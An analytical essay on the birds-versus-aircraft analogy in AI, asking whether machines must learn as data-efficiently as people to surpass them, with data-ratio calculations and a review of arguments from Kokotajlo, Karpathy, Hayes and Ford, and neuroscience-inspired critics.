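# Birds, planes and machine intelligence: must AI learn as efficiently as people to surpass them?

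## The argument and the two claims inside it

The comparison between birds and aircraft is one of the older analogies in artificial intelligence (AI). For centuries people who wanted to fly studied birds, and many built machines with flapping wings. The machines that eventually worked had rigid wings and engines, and later aircraft fly faster than any bird and carry loads no bird could lift. People are the best working example of what AI engineers want to build, as birds once were for flight, and researchers disagree about how closely a machine has to resemble people.

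People have drawn several lessons from this history, and one has become more important as AI developers have trained their systems on ever larger bodies of text. The argument is that aircraft surpassed birds without being as efficient, so a machine could surpass people at intellectual work even if it learns far less efficiently than they do. If this is right, present systems could become more capable than people despite needing so much data to learn.

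The argument depends on the distinction between learning efficiency and competence, which are easily confused. Learning efficiency, also called sample efficiency or data efficiency, is how much skill a learner gains per unit of experience. Competence is how well a system performs a task after training, however much training it needed. If one student takes five years to master a language and another reaches the same level in one, they have the same competence but very different learning efficiency.

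With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Aircraft outperform birds at important parts of flying, above all speed and load.
2. Aircraft do this without flapping, so they do not work the way birds work.
3. Aircraft do this without a bird's economy: they use far more energy for the flying they do.
4. Intelligence is like flight in the respects that matter. Competence corresponds to speed and load, and the experience a learner consumes corresponds to the energy a flyer consumes.
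5. Flight is a fair guide to what happens when engineers try to rival something in nature.

Conclusion: AI can exceed human competence without matching the efficiency of human learning.

This is an argument from analogy, so even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only more or less probable. Several points are open to doubt. Aircraft may beat birds only at narrow tasks, and only where people provide runways and fuel. They may also be more efficient than premise 3 allows. Training data may not play the same role in learning that fuel plays in flight, and flight may be an unusually favorable case.

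The conclusion follows just as well, or as badly, without premise 2, the one about flapping. That premise supports a separate conclusion, that AI can exceed human competence without working the way a brain works. Writers who use the analogy often move from one conclusion to the other, so it helps to name them separately.

The same facts also support a more modest argument. Suppose someone holds, as a general rule, that no machine can beat a natural system without matching its efficiency. A single aircraft that outflies birds but is less efficient than they are refutes the rule, and this argument doesn't need premises 4 and 5. But it removes only one reason for thinking that AI must learn efficiently. There might be another reason specific to intelligence, and aircraft are not evidence for or against it.

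### Why one claim can hold without the other

The mechanism claim is that a machine can match a natural system's function without copying how it works, as planes fly without flapping their wings. The efficiency claim is that a machine can exceed a natural system's performance while using far more of some resource. In flight that resource is energy, and in learning it is experience.

The mechanism claim can be true while the efficiency claim is false. A flying machine has to lift its own fuel, and engines could have turned out so heavy, and used so much fuel, that no powered aircraft could outfly a bird until it was as economical as one. Rigid wings would still have been the solution, with no need to flap, so the mechanism claim would be true of flight. The efficiency claim would be false, because aircraft would have had to match birds' economy before surpassing them.

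Real gliders illustrate a similar point. A glider has rigid wings and no engine, so it flies without flapping and burns no fuel. We therefore cannot infer how much energy a machine uses from the fact that it does not flap.

In AI, too, one claim could be true and the other false. Suppose that useful training text ran out well before machines reached human competence, and that only a design that learned as efficiently as a child could improve further. That design might still work nothing like a brain, in which case AI would need to learn efficiently but would not need to imitate the brain.

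A machine can also resemble an animal without being as efficient. An inventor could build one that flaps like a bird and wastes most of its energy. Today's neural networks are arguably closer to this case than to the aircraft. Their design, which connects many simple units, is loosely inspired by the brain, but they need far more text than a person does. So the complaint that AI is too unlike the brain is separate from the complaint that it learns too wastefully, and answering one does not answer the other.

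### How large the difference in learning is

Language offers the easiest comparison because words can be counted on both sides. The usual figure for the human side comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023 in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. The competition's main track limits training data to that number of words, a limit that *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes as developmentally realistic.

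A total of 100 million words is a generous but reasonable upper bound on what a child hears by adolescence, which is enough for the comparison. Spread over the twelve years before adolescence, it comes to nearly 23,000 words a day, or about two and a half hours of unbroken speech at 150 words a minute. Some children will hear less.

On the machine side the relevant quantity is the text used in pretraining, the first and most data-heavy stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers count this text in tokens, the units a language model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than words. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the developers used 36 trillion tokens. The ratio is then:

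36,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 100,000,000 words = 360,000

That division mixes tokens with words. A common rule of thumb for English counts a token as three quarters of a word, which would reduce the training text to 27 trillion words and the ratio to 270,000. A child who hears 100 million words every twelve years would need more than three million years to hear 27 trillion. The rule is rough for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages and dialects, but the gap would still be very large under any plausible conversion.

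The result also does not depend on picking an especially large training run. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of 125,000. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, fits more text into each token than the others it was compared with, and the paper estimates that those would have counted the same text as more than 15 trillion tokens. Both runs put the gap at roughly five orders of magnitude, a factor in the hundreds of thousands. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to runs of between 100 billion and a trillion words. Both of these recent runs are much larger than that.

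It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a child learns 360,000 times as efficiently as Qwen3. Efficiency is skill divided by experience, so the comparison has two parts:

child's efficiency ÷ model's efficiency = (child's skill ÷ model's skill) × (model's experience ÷ child's experience)

The count of words and tokens supplies only the last term. If the child and the model were equally skilled, the child's advantage would be 360,000 to 1. If the model had a hundred times the child's skill, the advantage would shrink to 3,600 to 1. Nobody has a scale for comparing the skill of a twelve-year-old with that of a system that has read textbooks and computer code in bulk, so the overall ratio has no definite value. But the model would need hundreds of thousands of times the child's skill to match the child's efficiency, and it is hard to know what that would mean.

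One way round the problem is to test the same skill in models trained on different amounts of text. The BabyLM competition gives every entrant the same budget of text and the same tests, which cover grammar, practical language tasks and generalisation. The winning entries, which used the LTG-BERT design, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Most of the extra text was unnecessary, at least for those tests, so we should be cautious about treating the gap as a fixed property of machines.

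The gap also varies with what is being learned. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around children between six and thirty-six months old. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on tasks involving meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on artificially generated text. Results also differed considerably from one child's transcripts to another's. The weaker gains in meaning and world knowledge are roughly what one would expect if children learn much about the world by looking at and handling things, since transcripts don't capture that experience. A word count omits it too, and so probably overstates how efficiently children learn, though it is hard to say by how many words.

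These qualifications bear more on how large the gap is than on whether it exists. Today's language models become competent by training on vastly more words than a person ever hears. The efficiency claim is that this need not stop them from surpassing people.

### What the early uses of the analogy were for

The flight analogy is much older than training runs of this size. The texts mostly suggest that its first users were arguing about mechanism, for or against, and that the efficiency claim became prominent later, though some complicate this account.

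Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, gave a plain version of the mechanism claim in his 1968 article "Computers Then and Now", in a passage reproduced by the quotation site AZ Quotes. He doubted that the methods of AI were right for designing automatic assembly machines. Without appealing to economy, he argued that animals and machines differ in their materials and principles, and that engineers who took animals as their model had usually been misled, as the builders of flapping-wing aircraft were.

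The best-known version of the argument is a sentence in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. They write that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes the sentence in a footnote to its own case for reverse-engineering human intelligence. Russell and Norvig were explaining why AI researchers had put so little effort into passing the Turing Test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. They argue that it is better to study the principles of intelligence than to duplicate an example of it, just as aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake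 for other pigeons.

The fullest early treatment is *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford with a section headed "On Computational Wings". Hayes and Ford are more sympathetic than most to the people who tried to copy birds. They point out that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts mattered. But in their account, progress came when the Wright brothers split the problem into separate functions, such as lift, lateral stability and power-to-weight ratio, and solved these one at a time with whatever worked, including box kites and launch catapults. Hayes and Ford conclude that AI should likewise stop trying to build artificial people and instead make machines that extend human abilities, however unlike people those machines turn out to be.

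In their paper, Hayes and Ford call birds "incredibly efficient and clever flyers" and say that engineers still look to them for inspiration. The remark about efficiency is close to premise 3 and would help someone defending the efficiency claim, but Hayes and Ford draw no conclusion from it. They also say that an aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, though they doubt that one will ever land on a branch. Their point is that a machine can be better than a bird at some things and worse at others without being a failed bird.

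*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) uses a parable about flight to criticize the Turing Test. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar screens, however long they watch. Helicopters and jets fail this Seagull Test, and so do bats and hummingbirds. Anything that passes surely flies, but the test detects only flight like that of a Nordic seagull. French argued that the Turing Test has the same defect because it detects only human-like intelligence.

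French did not need to argue for the mechanism claim, because his readers already accept that a jet flies, and the parable depends on their accepting it. He did have to argue for his claim about experience. An interrogator could ask how plausible "Flugly" sounds as a child's name for a teddy bear, and French held that a machine could answer as people do only if it had lived in the world as people have. That claim is about the kind of experience a machine would need to pass for human, and nothing follows from it about how much experience a machine would need to be competent.

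Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, told a different story in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". Researchers into artificial flight in the 1890s travel through time to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. Back home, they try to reproduce what they saw and make good progress on the seats and windows. Brooks thought AI researchers were similarly copying the obvious features of human intelligence, such as explicit reasoning, and neglecting perception and movement, which had taken far longer to evolve.

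In Brooks's parable the aircraft stands for the human mind, and there is no bird. Brooks objected to copying the wrong parts, which is compatible with copying the right ones. He took evolution as a guide, building simple insect-like robots before attempting anything more ambitious. If the parable bears on the mechanism claim, its lesson is that we cannot know which parts of a mechanism are dispensable until we understand it.

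The submarine comparison differs from the others because it makes a point about words. In *The threats to computing science* (1984), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that the question whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". What a submarine does is the same whether or not we call it swimming. The remark was a passing swipe at Turing in a conference address on the harm that inflated expectations did to computing science, though people now often quote it as a defence of machine intelligence. In the same address Dijkstra mocked as a dogma the belief that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper, so quoting him does little to support the conclusion that AI will surpass people.

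Wilkes, Russell and Norvig, and Hayes and Ford all defended the mechanism claim, French took it for granted, and Brooks complicated it, while Dijkstra was talking about something else. None of them argued that aircraft succeed despite being wasteful. A likely explanation is that the successful AI Hayes and Ford had in mind consisted largely of expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge within a narrow field. Engineers wrote much of that knowledge in by hand, and there is little reason to ask how efficiently a machine learns when it learns little from experience.

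It is harder to establish when the efficiency claim became prominent. By 2016 Lake and colleagues were arguing that machines did not learn as efficiently as people, and in 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the history of flight to argue directly against appeals to the brain's efficiency. Yet the older claim persisted. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) asks again whether AI should think like people, given that aeroplanes do not fly like birds. It also raises the possibility that designs unlike the brain are more efficient than designs modelled on it, which is nearly the reverse of premise 3. A second argument seems to have developed alongside the first, using the same example, flight.

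People in the field now hold three positions. Defenders of the argument hold that AI can surpass people without learning as they do, because a machine with plenty of data and computing power doesn't need to be efficient, just as an aircraft with a fuel tank doesn't. Some opponents dispute the history. They say that aircraft designers learned a great deal from birds, and that AI researchers should expect to learn a great deal from people. The other opponents could accept everything the argument says about aircraft and still reject its conclusion, because they think that learning quickly from little experience is a large part of intelligence. In their view, a machine that needs 360,000 childhoods' worth of text to become competent has not yet matched people in that part of intelligence.

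## The case that AI can surpass people without learning as they do

The fullest defence of this position is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on forecasting, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Kokotajlo argued that the human brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because the brain would have these properties whether or not such AI was near. (Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.) He was answering the common argument that transformative AI is a long way off because the brain has these properties and artificial neural networks are not much like it.

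He asks when AI will arrive, which is a different question from whether AI can surpass people while learning less efficiently than they do. The two are closely connected, because if machines don't need to learn efficiently, their failure to do so today is no reason to expect a long wait.

### Shorty and Longs

The essay opens with two side-by-side conversations between Shorty, who expects a breakthrough soon, and Longs, who doesn't. One is about AI at the time Kokotajlo wrote, and the other is about flying machines in the late 1800s. The two conversations match almost word for word.

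Shorty argues that because brains are giant neural networks, giant artificial networks might reach human-level intelligence, just as winged machines that paddle through the air might fly because birds do. Longs replies that artificial networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error to adjust each connection, while the brain seems to do something else. Artificial networks also leave out neurotransmitters and the glial cells that surround neurons, and brains can grow new neurons and reassign regions after an injury. Kokotajlo took this list of differences verbatim from a friend who had read a draft, then wrote a matching list for flight, in which birds flap while machines have propellers, machine designs ignore the air that seeps between feathers, and birds regrow feathers and flesh.

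Shorty thinks most of these differences don't matter, because progress depends on a few key variables. Kokotajlo admits that he never defines the term, but he seems to mean the quantities whose growth does most to make a technology feasible. For flight, Shorty picks the engine's power-to-weight ratio, the power it delivers per kilogram of engine. Once engines beat bird muscle on that measure, people should be able to build a flying machine within a few years. For AI, Shorty picks the size of the network and the length of its training. The corresponding milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo estimated that the largest network when he wrote was about a thousandth of the brain's size.

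Longs doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are. Brains learn faster than artificial networks and from less data, and nobody knows why, just as nobody in the 1800s knew how birds soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing. Longs also argues that evolution took billions of generations to produce people and birds, and that engineers may need a search on a similar scale.

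The parallel is persuasive because we know how the second conversation, about flight, turned out. Longs was right about the differences between birds and machines, and aircraft arrived anyway. But if Longs had made the same speech in 1800, it would have been right that aircraft were far off, since they took another century to arrive. So we can't tell when a machine will arrive from a list of differences, or from the fact that someone once gave such a list and was wrong. AI might be where flight was in 1900 or where it was in 1800, and Shorty needs the claim about key variables to say which.

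### How a stronger engine makes up for a worse design

Kokotajlo argues that computing power can replace insight in two ways. Researchers can use it to search for good designs. They can also use it to make networks larger and train them for longer, which he thinks is arguably more important because a cruder design may work with enough size and training.

Flight offers an exact version of the idea, which some textbook mechanics brings out. An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag, which equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio (the lift it gets for each unit of air resistance). The power it needs is drag times speed, and the engine delivers that power through a propeller that wastes some of it. Putting these together gives the lowest power-to-weight ratio that will keep the aircraft up:

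required power-to-weight ratio = (g × speed) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency × engine's share of total mass)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In round numbers, an early biplane might have a speed of 13 metres per second, a lift-to-drag ratio of 8, a propeller that is 70% efficient and an engine that makes up a quarter of the total mass. The engine must then deliver about 91 watts per kilogram of its own mass. A builder who knew less about wings and propellers, and achieved only half the lift-to-drag ratio and half the propeller efficiency, could make up for it with an engine that delivered four times as much power per kilogram, about 364 watts.

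Kokotajlo makes the point without the formula, arguing that better engines make it easier to find a design that works. Even if the Wright brothers had never lived and nobody else had had their insights, he writes, people would eventually have flown, because engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight would have allowed very simple and inefficient designs. He doesn't claim that more power would make any design work, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a hundred times as much.

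Nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. Kokotajlo relies instead on evidence, supported by theory, that larger networks perform better. If a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime is too hard to get right, he suggests making it ten times larger and training it ten times longer.

He also deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, which makes the milestone hard to apply. Qwen3's training text was about 360,000 times what a child hears, so if we measure training by words, developers passed a human lifetime long ago. But the model still has far fewer adjustable connections than a brain. The milestone requires both size and training time to reach the human level, and Kokotajlo does not say whether much more training can make up for a smaller network. Until someone defines the measures, we can't say when Shorty's "few years" begin.

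### Why the brain would be efficient anyway

Kokotajlo thinks the brain would look no different even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI. Most of his reasons concern the demands on an animal's resources.

A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth even harder, so natural selection favours fitting the same abilities into less tissue. Gaining more experience is also dangerous. An animal with a childhood ten times as long has many more chances to be eaten or have an accident before it reproduces, which makes instincts that spare it some learning valuable. But evolving better wiring takes almost no extra resources, because natural selection is already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations.

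Some of the brain's complexity may also have little to do with ability. An animal born with a blank-slate brain might be highly capable and still have no interest in reproducing. Kokotajlo suggests that many instincts, and perhaps most of the brain's specialised parts, serve to give the animal the right goals. He adds that evolved designs are hard to understand even where simple ones would work. Before the Wrights, people watched buzzards glide to the horizon without moving their wings and could not work out what held them up.

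The burden of a long childhood is the reason that matters most for learning efficiency. If he is right about it, people learn from little experience partly because gathering more was very dangerous for their ancestors. To get more training text, a developer spends money and computing time. Quite possibly, our ancestors needed efficient learning to survive, whereas for a machine it is only convenient.

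A small calculation shows what Kokotajlo means when he calls the brain's efficiency "almost zero evidence". Suppose someone thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. They also think the brain would have a 95% chance of being complex and efficient if AI is easy, and 99% if AI is hard. Learning that the brain is complex and efficient should then raise their probability that AI is hard from 50% to about 51%.

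The calculation uses only facts about the brain. Researchers have also tried for decades to give machines some ability and failed, which is a different kind of evidence. Such a failure is more likely if the ability is hard to engineer, so Kokotajlo's argument about evolution doesn't cancel this evidence.

### The two-part test

Kokotajlo says that anyone who objects that AI lacks some property of brains must argue both that transformative AI probably needs this property and that engineers won't find it fairly quickly once they have enough size and training time. On the first point, aircraft never needed to flap, soar or take off from rough ground. On the second, engineers can search for what is missing as evolution did, but more efficiently. They can also increase size and training time further to make the search easier, and they can borrow from biology. He thinks the history of powered flight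 shows that such methods can be enough.

The test seems to me a fair standard for proving that AI is far away, but an argument could fail it and still give some reason to doubt that AI is near.

A lower standard is enough for that purpose. If a property has a 50% chance of being necessary and, if necessary, a 50% chance of taking decades to achieve, then that property alone gives a 25% chance of a long delay.

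Learning efficiency is Kokotajlo's own worked example. In its weak form, the objection is that people learn from far less data than machines do, that a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled, and that transformative AI must therefore be distant. Kokotajlo answers that a bird as wasteful of energy as an aircraft would be disabled too, and would probably die quickly, yet aircraft work fine. For the energy figures he relies on a table in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*

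If the figures support his claim, the example of aircraft removes one reason for thinking that a machine must learn efficiently. It doesn't show that a machine that learns slowly could do the work, which depends on the job, especially on whether it provides enough data.

Kokotajlo sees this and sketches a better version of the objection, drawing on the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In this version, the work that would transform the world offers too little data for slow learners, and larger networks won't close the gap for decades. He calls it a good argument but says he doesn't yet accept it. He made up its factual claims to be plausible without checking them, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about energy efficiency and flight control. Both would have been wrong, because aircraft didn't need to be as energy-efficient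 as birds and control was not so hard to achieve.

Some readers who commented on the essay disputed the claim that efficient learning is decades away. One argued that other kinds of algorithm already learn as efficiently as people, especially probabilistic programming, which expresses hypotheses as small programs that include random choices. Another cited EfficientZero, a program that appeared within a year of the essay and learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. That is impressive, but an Atari game is a small, closed world with a score on the screen, while the tasks in Kokotajlo's sketch include managing corporations and leading armies.

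### The engines of 1903

Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable for flight. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines and plot them by date. The graph shows engines improving over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where they match bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that engines had been the main constraint.

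Kokotajlo describes several problems with the data. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many early engines. Many of the steam entries use the weight of an entire locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this changes the overall picture. He estimates that human muscle at its best delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so the first aircraft engines may have been the first power source much better than a person flapping or pedalling.

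Two American projects of 1903 make a good test of the claim. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had government money and an outstanding engine, which his assistant Charles Manly had developed from a design by Stephen Balzer. Langley's full-sized machine, the Aerodrome, fell into the Potomac River on 7 October and again on 8 December. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew in North Carolina with a much weaker engine. In round figures:

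Wright engine: 12 horsepower ÷ 80 kg ≈ 110 watts per kilogram

Manly-Balzer engine: 52 horsepower ÷ 94 kg ≈ 410 watts per kilogram

The weights are approximate, and the second includes cooling water. Bird flight muscle delivers about 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight and perhaps four times that in a steep take-off. The Wrights' engine was near the bottom of this range, and Langley's was near the top.

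Langley's engine matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, but his Aerodrome crashed and he was not the first to fly. He blamed the launching catapult, and later engineers have often blamed a weak airframe, but neither explanation involves a shortage of power. The formula for the required power-to-weight ratio helps explain these failures. A stronger engine makes up for a draggy wing or a poor propeller, but the formula has no term for the strength of the frame or the pilot's ability to keep the machine level. The Aerodrome was an enlarged version of steam-powered models that Langley had flown without a pilot in 1896, so a good engine and a layout that worked at a smaller size were not enough.

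Kokotajlo could reply that Langley's failure is no surprise. He knew the usual story, in which the Wrights won because they studied birds and experimented patiently. He accepts that insight and experiment helped decide who invented flight, but denies that they decided which decade it happened in. On his view, engines were good enough by 1903 for several teams to have a chance, the Wrights had the better design, and if they had failed someone else would have succeeded before long.

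This is plausible, but the graph can't establish it. While engines improved in the 1890s, glider experimenters were also gaining practice in the air and measuring lift. If that work had come twenty years later, the aeroplane might have come later too. When two causes develop together, plotting one against the date of success can't show which set the date. The Wrights' success with the weaker engine gives some reason to think that design knowledge also affected the timing, since without it they would have had to wait for a better engine.

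In a later online discussion, a critic of this kind of forecast complained that the flight example was off by an order of magnitude. The critic added that it was not a prediction, because Kokotajlo was explaining a past event, even if he had not yet looked up the figures. A defender agreed that the same guess would have been far more impressive in 1890, but thought that being right to within an order of magnitude would be excellent for a forecast of AI. Whether it would be depends on how fast the variable grows. An error of that size moves the forecast date by two years if the variable grows tenfold every two years, but by fifty years if tenfold growth takes that long.

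Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence. He does not claim that transformative AI will arrive when networks reach the size of a brain and train for a lifetime. He would like a more thorough study of attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature. He says that if flight proved typical of them, this would be strong evidence that transformative AI is near. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample.

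### What power could not fix, and what evolved only once

Kokotajlo's example of power replacing insight was mistaken. He had imagined a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity, a helicopter rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. A reader pointed out that the low centre of gravity would not steady it, a common error called the pendulum rocket fallacy. A pendulum swings back because its pivot is fixed, but the rotors tilt with the craft, so their thrust tilts too and nothing turns the craft upright. He added a correction to the essay, and in a later review he wrote that the example had contradicted the point he wanted to make, though he still endorsed the essay as a whole.

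The error matters more than he allows, because it concerns control, which the formula also leaves out. Small drones now fly with several rotors and very crude airframes, rather as he imagined, but they depend on sensors and software that correct their tilt many times a second. Plentiful power made the airframe simpler but did nothing to keep it stable. Poor learning efficiency may be like drag, in which case enough text and computing power will overcome it. Or it may be more like instability, which no amount of power cures. We can't tell which from Kokotajlo's essay.

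Another reader thought the analogy made intelligence look too easy. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. If easier things evolve more often, flight was the easier problem. A reply divided intelligence into parts, such as memory, imitation, reasoning and efficient learning. Perhaps only people have all of them, but other animals have most. Dolphins can learn a new game from a trainer within minutes, whereas AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, may need thousands of years' worth of play.

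Other readers objected that species can share an ability because they inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case it evolved only once. One commenter thought that mammals and birds inherited their learning circuits from a very early vertebrate, possibly as far back as the lampreys, but left open whether octopuses evolved theirs independently. The person who had mentioned dolphins conceded that efficient learning might be that old, but still found it plausible that it was not much harder to evolve than flight.

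If the parts of intelligence did evolve separately, Shorty faces a further problem. One participant noted that a mind assembled from many distinct modules does not look like something engineers could get by enlarging a simple network. The reply therefore makes intelligence look easier to evolve but harder to produce by Shorty's method. Still, the original objection is not decisive, because how often a trait evolved depends partly on whether its benefits to an animal outweighed its drawbacks, and large brains burden animals in ways that large computers do not burden companies.

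### Ghosts and animals

A more recent version of the comparison is much more tentative. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025) in response to an interview with Richard Sutton, who is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Karpathy reports that Sutton wants machines to learn from their own experience of the world, as animals do, without first imitating a huge body of human text. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, the job would be almost finished.

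Karpathy doubts that animals are evidence for such learning from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born. It could not learn to do so that quickly by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards, so evolution must have supplied much of what it needs. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but pretraining, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", uses enormous amounts of internet text to give a network a starting point.

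He calls the systems that this process produces "ghosts". They are imperfect replicas of people, distilled statistically from what people have written, and he thinks of them as a different kind of intelligence from an animal's. Further training could gradually make them more like animals, or they could move further away and remain permanently unlike animals, while still being very useful and changing the world. He writes of the second possibility, "It's possible that ghosts:animals :: planes:birds."

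He presents this version of the mechanism claim only as a possibility. He does not argue that ghosts can succeed despite learning inefficiently, so the line gives the efficiency claim little direct support. He also says he has "double digit percent uncertainty" about his broader views on what AI should take from animals.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy said he hesitates to take inspiration from animals because their brains are the product of an optimisation process that developers are not running. Patel objected that pretraining and evolution do different things. The human genome holds about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge.

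Karpathy accepted part of this. He answered that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, including the ability to learn a new task from material in its input without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. He suspected that the facts were holding models back, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge while keeping the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". The result would be a ghost that learns better and stores less knowledge, which suggests that he does not consider efficient learning dispensable.

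Karpathy also did not think that the language models of 2025, which he called ghosts, were already the equivalent of aeroplanes. He told Patel that agents, systems meant to carry out work as an employee would, could not simply be told something and remember it, and that fixing this and their other shortcomings would take about a decade. The following month, in *The space of minds*, he described animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences, which leaves plenty of room for minds unlike ours. But he still thought researchers could adapt powerful ideas from animals that language-model agents lacked, and in *Animals vs Ghosts* he suggested starting with curiosity, fun and culture.

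## The case that aircraft succeeded by learning from birds

Karpathy would borrow a few ideas from animals. Other researchers think AI needs to borrow much more, and they cite the history of flight as evidence. They argue that people who point out that aeroplanes don't flap have forgotten how the inventors of the aeroplane worked.

Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, makes this case most sharply in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a commentary on Lake and colleagues' paper. He finds the remark about flapping ironic because, in his account, people learned that flight doesn't require flapping by watching eagles soar on rising air. He includes a comic strip about a flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds. The researcher defines an objective function for flight, a formula that scores how well a machine does, and ends up building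 a catapult.

George compares the deep learning (training of many-layered neural networks) of 2017 to a catapult. He grants that a catapult is extremely useful and sometimes better than flying. It would score well on distance, but it can't steer or stay up. One network had learned to play the Atari game *Breakout* at what its developers called human level, but George's team found that just changing the picture's brightness badly damaged its play. He wanted to reserve the phrase "human-level" for systems that learn from few examples, cope with situations unlike their training and take on new tasks.

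The comic strip is a fair warning about badly chosen scores. But a researcher who had never seen a bird could notice that a catapult doesn't steer, and change the score. It is also less clear now which machines count as catapults, because today's language models handle a far wider range of tasks than a *Breakout* player. Someone could accept George's distinction and still disagree with him about where those models fall.

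Lake and colleagues are more cautious. They quote Russell and Norvig on the Wright brothers in a footnote and reply in the text around it. They call it "perfectly reasonable" to build AI without looking to people, and say that their article has little to do with such work. But as long as natural intelligence is the best example of intelligence, they expect studying it to keep helping AI, especially at tasks that people do well. This reason for studying people would lapse if machines became the better example. Lake and colleagues included speech recognition and language understanding in their 2016 list of things people did better than machines, and machines have gained a great deal of ground on both since then.

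Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, give the fullest answer to the flight analogy in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They make two objections to the common refrain that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. First, aviation's pioneers did study birds, and some engineers still do. Second, aeronautical engineers are not trying to reach "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers are trying to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. Zador and colleagues say that if engineers did want a machine that could fly through dense forest and land on a branch, they should pay close attention to birds.

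The strength of the objection about aims depends on what "human-level" means. If it means doing the whole range of things people can do, the objection has force, because no aircraft does everything a bird does. But Zador and colleagues also propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build dams. This test resembles the Seagull Test in French's parable and has the same drawback. A machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail if it didn't build them the way beavers do. The argument from flight is only that AI can exceed human competence, and a machine could do that without passing for a person.

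AI's own history contains evidence for both sides. Zador and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, and that reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals learn. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, supports the other side. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that it seems to require information to travel backwards along nerve fibres. Engineers kept using it, and Lake and colleagues, who favour learning from people, think it is very good that they did.

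### What Cayley and Lilienthal took from birds

George Cayley, the English inventor of the fixed-wing glider, filled his notebooks in the 1790s with thoughts on how animals propel themselves, from caterpillars to herons to sea lions. In 1799 he engraved on a silver disc a craft with a fixed wing for lift, separate paddles for propulsion and a tail for steering. A bird's wings provide most of its lift, propulsion and control. In *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (2023), Harvey, de Croon and colleagues begin the modern part of their history with Cayley. They don't credit him by name with separating the three functions, but they say the separation set the direction of aircraft design for a century and came more from engineering thought than from watching animals.

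Watching animals may still have helped. Cayley remarked in 1809 that large birds at full speed can skim along for some time with their wings outstretched and still. Anyone who sees this can work out that holding a body up and driving it forward are separate tasks. So George's claim about soaring eagles is at least roughly right as history. Birds gave people evidence that lift doesn't require flapping, though they offered no model for the propeller that would drive the machine instead.

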